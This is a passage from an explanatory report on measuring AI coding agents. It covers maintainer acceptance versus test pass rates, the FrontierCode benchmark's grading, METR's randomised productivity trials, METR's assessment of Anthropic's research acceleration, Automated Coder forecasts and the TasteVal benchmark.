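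Converting the results into time horizons makes the difference look larger. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant being accepted by the maintainers. GPT-5's fell from 39 minutes to 2. These figures are rough because most SWE-bench Verified tasks take a person less than an hour and the fitted curves extend beyond the data.

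METR found weaker evidence that acceptance is also improving more slowly. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference could be chance. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the pass rate. The study therefore doesn't establish whether the gap is widening.

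### How much the study says about agents

Each agent had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas programmers usually revise a pull request after feedback. The human fixes in the baseline had already been through that process. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. An agent told to "use the existing function" might have corrected its work quickly, and METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems with quality and project standards.

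A core fault is harder to excuse because the agent submitted a fix that didn't work and the tests missed it. Feedback might still help, but only if a person first finds the fault. METR suggests that the gap between passing tests and being accepted makes it somewhat less surprising that AI tools slowed experienced developers in its earlier study.

The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was released in 2025. The study has no acceptance rate for later models, which pass nearly all of SWE-bench Verified, so subtracting 24 points from a 2026 model's score would be a guess. The sample also covers only one scaffold and three of the benchmark's 12 projects, all long-established Python software.

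The review conditions could have distorted the result in either direction. The maintainers couldn't run the automatic checks that their projects normally run on every pull request. They may also have recognised some of the human fixes, which are part of their own code. If that made them more lenient towards those fixes, the baseline is too high and the models' adjusted rates are too low.

### Tests that are too lax and too strict

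METR's results suggest that SWE-bench Verified's tests are too lax, while OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark mostly found tests that were too strict. Both can be right, because they looked at different samples. METR's main analysis used changes that had passed the tests, so it could find bad code that the tests accepted but not good code that they rejected. OpenAI reviewed tasks that o3 often failed, where overly strict tests are most likely to be found. One set of tests can have both faults. For example, refund tests might require the name `late_refund` but never check a cancellation exactly 48 hours ahead.

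OpenAI's finding challenges METR's assumption that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. METR checked this assumption on 31 failing changes covering 27 tasks and found a valid change for only one task. But it hadn't chosen the changes at random, and with so few tasks, the true share of such tasks could be as high as about 19%. At that rate, the average gap would fall to roughly 12 points.

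An evaluator who wants to know the net effect on a model's score has to review random samples of both passes and failures, because reviewing only passes can only lower the score and reviewing only failures can only raise it.

### FrontierCode

FrontierCode builds the maintainer's judgement into the benchmark, so nobody has to review each new solution by hand. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain and defined what they would merge. The first version had 150 tasks from 36 repositories. The agent gets a short task description and the project's rules on testing and style, and has to infer the rest from the code.

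Each task has two kinds of criteria. Blockers check for faults that would stop the maintainer from merging the change, such as wrong behaviour or edits to unrelated files. The other criteria cover qualities such as readability. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that passes them all scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets. If a model passes the blockers on half its attempts and those solutions average 90%, it scores 45%. The score is therefore usually lower than the share of solutions that a maintainer would merge.

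The grading combines several methods:

- **Ordinary tests and commands** check that the code works and satisfies the project's build and style tools.
- **Reversed tests** run the agent's own tests on the old, faulty code. They have to fail there, which shows that they detect the problem.
- **Scope checks** limit which files the agent may change and by how much.
- **Adapted tests** deal with over-strict grading. A language model edits the tests to fit harmless differences, such as the name of a function, before they run.
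- **Model review** covers qualities that no program can check. A language model compares the change with a written criterion.

One task comes from a C++ program called jsonschema. The agent must create a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that adds the prefix "warning:" and prints to the standard error stream, then use it for every warning in the program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 called the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error stream. The output was correct, but the change failed a blocker. If a maintainer later altered `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of each warning would go there.

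Some programmers would consider this a minor point and merge the change, so a blocker can be too strict, much like a hidden test. But a careful programmer could work out this requirement from the purpose of the change, unlike the function name that the Pylint tests required.

To find such problems, each task's author tries to pass with a deliberately bad solution and then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference. If the bad one passes or the valid one fails, the author revises the criteria. The author also writes four solutions of varying quality to check that the scores separate them.

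### Results and the maker's interest

FrontierCode was hard at first. In June 2026, the top model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on Main, the benchmark's 100 hardest tasks. The newsletter Import AI (2026) raised the question of whether the benchmark would last a year. By October, the best score on Main in version 1.1 had reached 54.6%, and the company that made the benchmark had released a harder version.

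Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes tasks from 55% more repositories than version 1.1, with more blockers and reference solutions that change 89% more lines on average. The new version also puts more weight on thoroughness. If the instructions report a bug in one part of the code and a neighbouring part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost |
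|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

These results predate Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which announced two newer models on 9 November. The top two models in these results are close enough that their order could be chance, but both are far ahead of the rest. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* also ranks these two first in its test of working, well-designed code, with Opus 5.5 at 39.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 36.8%.

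Cognition sells Devin, a coding agent, and trains its own coding models. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the model's score of 50.0% on version 1.1, less than a point behind Claude Fable 5.1. SWE-2 scored 26 points lower on version 2.0. The drop is weak evidence that Cognition tuned SWE-2 to the older tasks, because Kimi K3, the model it was further trained from, fell by just as much and stayed about six points behind it. The new version also doesn't look like an advertisement for SWE-2, since the table Cognition published ranks SWE-2 sixth of eight models.

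FrontierCode's claimed accuracy is harder to assess. Lu and colleagues say in one place that it has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, and in another that it makes 81% fewer classification errors than other leading benchmarks. These are different claims, because classification errors also include false negatives. Datacurve put SWE-Bench Pro's false positive rate at 8%, so an 81% reduction would leave about 1.5%. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement, because Cognition did it internally and keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination.

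Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels that version "Not enough info". The page takes its figures from Cognition's leaderboard, where different models run in different scaffolds, including Devin. Cognition also reports each model at its best reasoning setting, which slightly favours models with more settings.

### Reviewers, written criteria and model graders

The three ways to judge code quality put the cost and the personal judgement in different places.

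| Method | Main cost | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Skilled time for every new solution | Each decision |
| Written criteria | Skilled time for every task, before any model runs | The choice of blockers and weights |
| Model grader | Computing, plus people to check its decisions | The grader's reading of each criterion |

Human review can catch unexpected faults, but it is expensive to repeat and varies between reviewers. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human-written fixes that their own projects had merged. METR gave each scikit-learn change to only one of that project's two maintainers, so the study doesn't show how often two people would disagree about the same code.

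Written criteria apply the same standard to every model. FrontierCode required more than 40 hours of work on each task, or at least 6,000 hours for the first 150, but its criteria can then be used to grade any number of models. Grading remains subjective, because a maintainer decides in advance whether a flaw should block acceptance, and the criteria will miss any fault their author didn't foresee.

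A model grader can apply criteria that require reading the code, with little human effort. It can also misinterpret those criteria, and a consistent misinterpretation would affect every score. When the model adapts tests, it may change one to fit a real bug, which would let bad code pass. Evaluators should use ordinary tests wherever they can and compare the model's other decisions with those of people.

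The booking company could combine all three. Model B passed 24 of its 30 tasks without file names, a pass rate of 80%. Suppose two engineers review those 24 changes, mixed with 20 that their colleagues wrote, without knowing who wrote which. They accept 15 of B's changes and 16 of their colleagues'. B's raw acceptance rate is 15/30, or 50%, and the human baseline is 16/20, or 80%. Dividing the first by the second gives B an adjusted rate of 62.5%. This figure is rough because the baseline comes from only 20 changes.

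The reasons for the nine rejections are more useful. If six of the changes were rejected for rewriting existing functions, the engineers can add a line to the instructions asking the agent to reuse existing code, then run the tasks again. They can also make reuse a written criterion and have a language model check it, after confirming that its judgments of the first 24 changes match their own. If most of the six problems disappear, the agent was already able to write acceptable code and only needed the instruction. If they remain, the engineers should expect to keep making those corrections themselves.

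## Measuring the time saved in real development work

An agent's code saves time only if asking for it and checking it take less time than writing it by hand. The uplift from AI, meaning the change in the speed or output of human work, therefore depends on the agent's success rate, how long the task would take without help, and how much of a person's attention the agent needs.

### When delegating a task pays

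Suppose a task takes a programmer 4 hours by hand. Writing instructions for an agent takes 15 minutes and reviewing the result takes 1 hour. If the result is unusable, the programmer throws it away and does the task by hand. On average, the programmer spends:

expected time = d + r + (1 − p)h

Here d is the time to delegate the task, r the time to review the result, h the time to do the task by hand, and p the chance that the agent's work is usable. At a 60% success rate, the expected time is 0.25 + 1 + 0.4 × 4, or 2.85 hours. At 30% it is 4.05 hours, slightly longer than the 4 hours the task takes by hand. The break-even success rate is (d + r)/h, or about 31%.

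An agent's pass rate can be much higher than p, the chance that its work is usable. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, so an agent with a 60% pass rate might produce usable work only 30% of the time.

Delegating short tasks is also less likely to save time. If a programmer could finish a task in an hour, spending an hour and a quarter on instructions and review would lose time even if the agent never failed.

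Knowing in advance which tasks the agent can do helps a great deal. If the programmer delegated only the 30% of tasks that would succeed and did the others by hand, the average would fall from 4.05 hours to about 3.2. Two people with the same agent can therefore get very different results.

The formula leaves out some of the time involved. If the programmer sits idle for an hour while the agent works, the 2.85 hours become 3.85. If one task in ten leaves a bug that later takes five hours to repair, that adds an average of half an hour per task.

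### METR's 2025 trial

The inputs to this calculation are hard to guess, so researchers have tried to measure the total effect directly. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which work people do with AI, so other differences tend to even out. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

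Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They submitted the finished code for the project's normal review and reported their total working time, including time spent on changes the reviewer requested. METR paid them $150 an hour.

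The researchers measured the effect as a percentage change in time:

change = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had forecast a 24% reduction, and even after the study they believed AI had cut their time by 20%. Outside economists and machine-learning specialists predicted even larger reductions, of 39% and 38% respectively.

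Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown, partly by labelling 143 hours of screen recordings. They found evidence that five contributed and evidence against six, while the other nine were unclear. Many of the five were specific to this setting, in which experts worked on large projects with demanding reviewers. In the delegation formula, these conditions mean a low h and a high r.

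Earlier experiments had found that AI sped people up by 56% and 21%, but on artificial tasks. In the first, developers wrote a very basic web server and could see the tests it had to pass. Field studies of real work had found that output rose by 14% to 51%, counted in lines of code, saved changes or pull requests. AI can raise those counts without getting more done, by writing longer code or splitting one change into several. METR avoided this by having developers define each task before the coin flip.

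The trial is now mostly out of date as a measure of AI tools, because it ended in June 2025 and models have improved a lot since. The developers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant, because many later estimates of how much AI helps come from asking people.

### The follow-up and why METR distrusts it

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR reported the results in February 2026.

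| Group | Change in task time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The minus signs mean that tasks took less time with AI. Some accounts mistakenly report a slowdown. This mistake is easy to make because METR's own post refers to "a speedup of -18%". An 18% cut in time means working about 1.22 times as fast. Both new intervals include zero, so neither result rules out the possibility that AI had no effect.

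METR considers these figures unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they offered, and thinks they probably underestimate AI's benefit. More developers than before refused to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, so those who expected the most from AI were the most likely to be missing. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

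Between 30% and 50% of the developers who joined told METR that they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

A few such omissions can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take two hours by hand and 10% less with AI, and two tasks that each take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total time from 56 hours to 18.4, or by 67%. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, the measured saving is only 10%.

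Some developers also failed to finish tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others did different kinds of work or produced code of different quality when they had AI, so the difference in time didn't reflect all of AI's effects.

When developers ran several agents at once, even the hours they spent on each task became uncertain. Suppose a developer supervises three agents for an hour and finishes three tasks. Recording an hour for each task would count three hours of work instead of one. Recording 20 minutes for each would be more accurate, but few people can remember precisely how they divided their attention.

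METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more. It also notes that the selection seemed to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the missing developers are among the heaviest users of AI, and their uplift would be the most useful to know.

### Comparing two AI models instead

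Researchers can avoid the refusals by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes a model, meaning it trains an existing model further.

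People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. No participant had to work without AI, and because the task was fixed, participants could not withhold tasks that suited AI best.

But the 1.8 compares one AI model with another, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI. It also comes from a single task with an easily measured goal. Someone working on a vague feature request might gain much less or much more from the newer model.

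### What people report about themselves

Surveys are far cheaper than trials, and the people doing the work know things that logs don't record. The problem is that, to say how much time AI saved, they must imagine how long the same work would have taken without it.

Developers in the 2025 trial thought AI had reduced the time their work took to 80% of normal, but it had raised it to 119%, about one and a half times what they believed. The error could be larger or smaller with different tools and people, so correcting other surveys by the same factor would be a mistake.

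AI companies have nonetheless used staff surveys as evidence about their own research. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's survey on the use of Claude Opus 4.6 and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on other evidence, METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from that model automating research was very low.

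Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what question produced a reported fourfold gain and how long people spent answering it. "Four times as productive" could mean finishing the usual work in a quarter of the time, or producing four times as much, including things nobody would have bothered to do by hand. These two outcomes can differ greatly in value.

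### Work logs and output counts

Companies also have internal records of what their staff and agents did. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* draws on such records to report that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

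Even if every line were as useful as before, an engineer does more than write code. In a July 2026 note, METR models a researcher's output as a mix of coding and other work. If AI makes each hour of coding g times as productive, the researcher's overall uplift U is:

U = [βgˢ⁻¹ + (1 − β)]^(1/(s−1))

Here β is the share of time the researcher spent on coding before AI, and s measures how easily extra code can replace other work. Suppose β is one half and g is 8.

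| How well code replaces other work | Uplift |
|---|---|
| Not at all (s = 0) | 1.8 times |
| Partly (s close to 1) | 2.8 times |
| Easily (s = 2) | 4.5 times |

In the first row, the researcher has to do all the other work, so even infinitely fast coding could only double the output. Thomas Kwa, who wrote the note, argues that under standard economic assumptions, Anthropic's code count implies an uplift above 2. His argument assumes that useful code also rose roughly eightfold, and Anthropic's caveat is a reason to doubt that.

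Transcripts of agents at work are more detailed. METR's *Notes* describe a study of 5,305 transcripts from its technical staff's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that aimed to find an upper limit on the productivity gain. An analyst can estimate how long each job in a transcript would take a person, but counting every job at its full length exaggerates the time saved, because people give agents some jobs they would otherwise have skipped.

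### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of these methods shows whether faster individual work makes a whole organisation faster. METR tried to find out in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

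Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR had the scores of unreleased models but did not ask to try the models itself. METR could date each model by when most Anthropic employees got access to it. The internal date matters because a model can already be helping with research while the public still has its predecessor.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

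Reasonable alternative analyses changed that estimate to anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered it to 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure arose either because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

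METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. But as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Readers can check only part of this. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and improving its models.

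Anthropic's public estimate was slightly lower. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company's August 2026 risk report described AI as speeding up its research significantly, though not yet twofold, and said its most concrete tests were becoming saturated. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and said it could plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

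### From faster progress to faster researchers

A doubling in the pace of model improvement doesn't measure time saved per person, and the two could differ greatly. Researchers still need computing power to test their ideas, and AI assistance doesn't supply it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. In that model, quadrupling labour alone only doubles the rate of discovery.

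Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, estimates that the underlying software progress must have sped up by a factor of two to three. Squaring that gives a labour speed-up of four to nine times. Because easy discoveries run out sooner when research moves faster, she raises the present figure to perhaps ten times. She notes that Anthropic staff informally report about twelve. The two figures are close, but this only weakly supports her estimate, since self-reports can be badly wrong and her estimate is very uncertain.

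Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. He applies the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's model, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling progress would take 3.5 times as much labour if labour alone increased, but only twice as much if computing power for experiments also doubled. He concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

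Tadepalli is concerned with the compute that researchers use to try out ideas, so METR's confidence about training compute doesn't settle the matter. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers faster, some of the resulting progress could reasonably count as AI's contribution. But separating the effect of compute from that of faster work matters a lot when estimating how many hours an engineer saves. The same doubling of progress is compatible with a labour speed-up of about twofold in one calculation and about tenfold in the other.

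### Choosing a method

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Whether AI changed the time spent on a set of tasks | People may refuse to work without AI or withhold tasks |
| Self-report | Where people find AI useful, and which jobs they avoid doing without it | People misjudge their own speed |
| Work logs and output counts | What people and agents produced, and how this changes over time | No record of how long the same work would have taken by hand |
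| Insider assessment | Whether a whole organisation's results are arriving faster | The cause is partly a judgement, and outsiders may not see the evidence |

The booking company could run its own small trial. To prevent engineers from withholding tasks, a manager could take 40 from the existing backlog before announcing the trial, then flip a coin for each one to decide whether engineers may use AI on it. The engineers would work on one trial task at a time and record the hours spent on instructions, coding and review. A month later, they would add the time spent fixing any bugs missed in review.

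With 40 tasks, the company could detect only a large effect. METR's first trial had 246 tasks, and its interval ran from 2% to 39% more time. If the company's tasks vary as much as METR's did, its interval would be about two and a half times as wide. A measured saving of 20% would then have an interval from 45% less time to 17% more. A measured saving of 50% would have an interval from roughly 27% to 66% less time. That would justify paying for the tool if it costs less than a quarter of what the company pays for engineers' time on such tasks.

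## Judging how much software work AI can take over

Even if a tool halves the time engineers spend on a set of coding tasks, their company may still need nearly as many engineers. A pass rate says even less about staffing, since an agent that passes 80% of a benchmark's tasks can't necessarily do 80% of anyone's job. To get from a coding score to a claim about automation, an evaluator has to establish four things:

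- The tasks represent the job.
- Code that passes the tests is usable.
- Supervising the agent takes little time.
- The rest of the job doesn't become the limit.

### From a pass rate to hours saved

The booking company's model B passed 24 of the 30 tasks without file names, or 80%. Those tasks were clear changes that take an engineer one to two hours. Suppose the company's records show that such changes take up 60% of its engineers' coding time. The other 40% goes to long projects, urgent faults and vague requests, which the test didn't cover, so the company has no evidence that B can help with them.

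In the blind review, the engineers accepted 15 of B's 30 attempts. Suppose a typical change takes 90 minutes by hand, while instructing the agent and reviewing its code takes 30 minutes. If the engineers redo the rejected half themselves, the average time is 30 + 0.5 × 90, or 75 minutes. That saves a sixth of the time on these changes and a tenth of all coding time. If coding takes 40% of the engineers' working week, the company saves 4% of the week.

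| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 80% |
| Attempts usable | 50% |
| Time saved on changes like these | 17% |
| Coding time saved | 10% |
| Working time saved | 4% |

A fairly small improvement in the agent could save much more time. If 90% of its work were usable and instructions and review took 12 minutes, each change would take an average of 21 minutes. The company would then save 18% of the working week, more than four times as much as before, although the pass rate might have risen by only 10 points.

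### When the rest of the job sets the pace

Programmers know the last step of this calculation as Amdahl's law, which originally described how much a computer gains when only part of a program runs faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here s is the share of working time that people spent on coding before AI, and k is how many times faster the coding becomes. If coding is 40% of the work and becomes 5 times faster, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.6 + 0.08), or 1.47. Even if coding took no time, the other 60% would remain, so the speed-up could not exceed 1/0.6, or 1.67.

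| Coding's share of the work | Coding 2 times faster | Coding 5 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 1.92 | 2.50 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 2.78 | 5.00 |

Making coding even faster soon adds little to the overall speed-up. If coding takes up 40% of the total work time, making it 10 times faster instead of 5 raises the overall speed-up only from 1.47 to 1.56. Keeping coding at 5 times faster and cutting the time spent on other work by a third would raise it to 2.08.

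The formula assumes that the other work stays the same, but faster coding can add to it. If reviewing the extra code takes 10% of engineers' original working time, the speed-up falls from 1.47 to 1.28.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) make a similar argument about the job as a whole in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*. They describe software development and many other kinds of knowledge work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". AI compresses the middle layer, where people carry out a plan, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect deciding and delivering to resist automation, however capable the models become.

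If they are right, s has a permanent ceiling. But deciding and delivering also include tasks that a model could do, such as comparing two designs or checking a release for faults. Each such task that AI takes over raises both s and the limit on the speed-up. Evaluators should therefore remeasure s periodically, because an old estimate could make the limit look lower than it is.

### The Automated Coder milestone

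The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, defines a milestone for coding alone, called the Automated Coder. This is an AI system so good that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Engineers could still be useful to a company that had reached the Automated Coder milestone. Suppose a company's coding output is 100 with both engineers and AI, 20 with engineers alone and 25 with AI alone. It has an Automated Coder because it would lose less output by giving up the engineers than by giving up the AI, but laying off the engineers would still cut its output by three quarters.

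The project's forecasting model estimates how much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder would need. It originally based this estimate on METR's time horizons. The forecasters chose the horizon they thought an Automated Coder would have, and the model estimated when AI systems would reach it.

A simplified version shows which assumptions matter most. Suppose the current 80% horizon is two hours and an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. That is a thousandfold increase, or about 10 doublings, which would take 55 months if the horizon doubles every 5.5 months and 40 months if it doubles every 4.

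In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecasts earlier, partly for this reason. Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5, because of METR's new task suite and results from newer models. Kokotajlo also lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the simplified version, that change moves the forecast about six months earlier.

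Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Each forecaster considers the event equally likely to happen before or after their median date.

The choice between one year and three is mostly a matter of judgement. In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that it is unclear which finite time horizon, if any, corresponds to an Automated Coder. They added two more methods, one based on uplift and one on revenue.

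### Forecasting from uplift and revenue

The uplift method uses the speed-up that AI gives programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so the forecasters assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. If U is today's uplift, U* is the uplift at the milestone and T is the doubling time in months, then:

months remaining = T × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 today and 20 for an Automated Coder, with the excess over 1 doubling every 5 months. That excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Starting from August 2026, that would put the milestone around May 2028.

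The answer depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. METR's second developer trial found an uplift of roughly 1.04 to 1.2, but Kokotajlo treats this as close to a lower bound because so many enthusiastic users stayed out of the trial. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an April 2026 survey. The next table shows how many months the milestone would take under different assumptions.

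| Uplift today | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 23 | 33 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 |
| 4 | 9 | 13 |

The doubling time also relies on self-reports. Anthropic's surveys implied that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean its excess over 1 doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. A bias that inflated the excess by the same proportion in every survey wouldn't affect the doubling time, but growing enthusiasm among respondents would make uplift appear to rise faster than it did.

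The revenue method assumes that the leading AI company's revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. It also relies on a guess about how much revenue an Automated Coder would bring in. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company can spare for its customers. The forecasters gave uplift the most weight.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which he found striking, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he chose the inputs for all three. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own values. Halstead thought the model was too confident, so he lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

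The project also compares actual progress with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances rapidly from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75%.

A critic quoted in the comments on the newsletter Second Thoughts objected that uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level, and that the 65% figure mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. A reply pointed out that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction. The objection matters more for software work, because uplift is the only one of these measures that directly concerns how fast people work.

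### Choosing experiments

An Automated Coder couldn't do all of an AI researcher's job, because researchers also decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. They often call this skill research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of it separately from coding by dividing the work between two agents.

The model under test, the Researcher, describes each experiment in words but can't write or run code. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it and reports the result. The Researcher then chooses the next experiment. Because every Researcher has the same Coder, differences in their scores come mainly from how they choose and interpret experiments.

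The benchmark has eight AI research tasks, on topics such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same Coder under the same limits, without AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline for that task.

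The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needed / chip hours the model needed

The multiplier compares how long an expert and a model take to reach the same score. If the expert finishes with a certain score after 40 hours and the model reaches that score after 20, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn average this across runs and tasks, with an adjustment for models far below the experts' level.

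Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, including salary.

The models' final results improved much more slowly, doubling relative to the experts' final scores every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models' speed at reaching a given score has therefore improved faster than their final results.

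Splitting the work between two agents doesn't seem to have hurt the models' performance. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 as the Researcher and 0.80 when it did the whole job alone. On four tasks, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 when the scoring method was hidden and the model had to work out its own measure of progress, as researchers often do. With so few tasks, this drop could be chance. The experts had also been able to see the scoring method, so 0.54 understates how the model would compare with people under the same conditions.

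Jaffe and Sherburn also used a language model to label 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. None contained a component new to the research literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined existing methods and only 8% changed a method's structure. The tasks may not have required invention.

A clearer weakness in the transcripts was that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely than the best human researchers to mistake random variation for improvement. Those researchers first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that.

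*TASTE*, an earlier benchmark from Anthropic, tests research judgement by having the model choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs. The correct choice is the one experienced safety researchers preferred, and other researchers agree with those labels about 77% of the time. TasteVal instead rewards experiments that lead to better results, even if experts would have advised against them. But it gives the model its research problem, so it doesn't test whether the model can pick a problem worth solving. Models still did poorly on METR's judgement tasks, which are closer to that skill.

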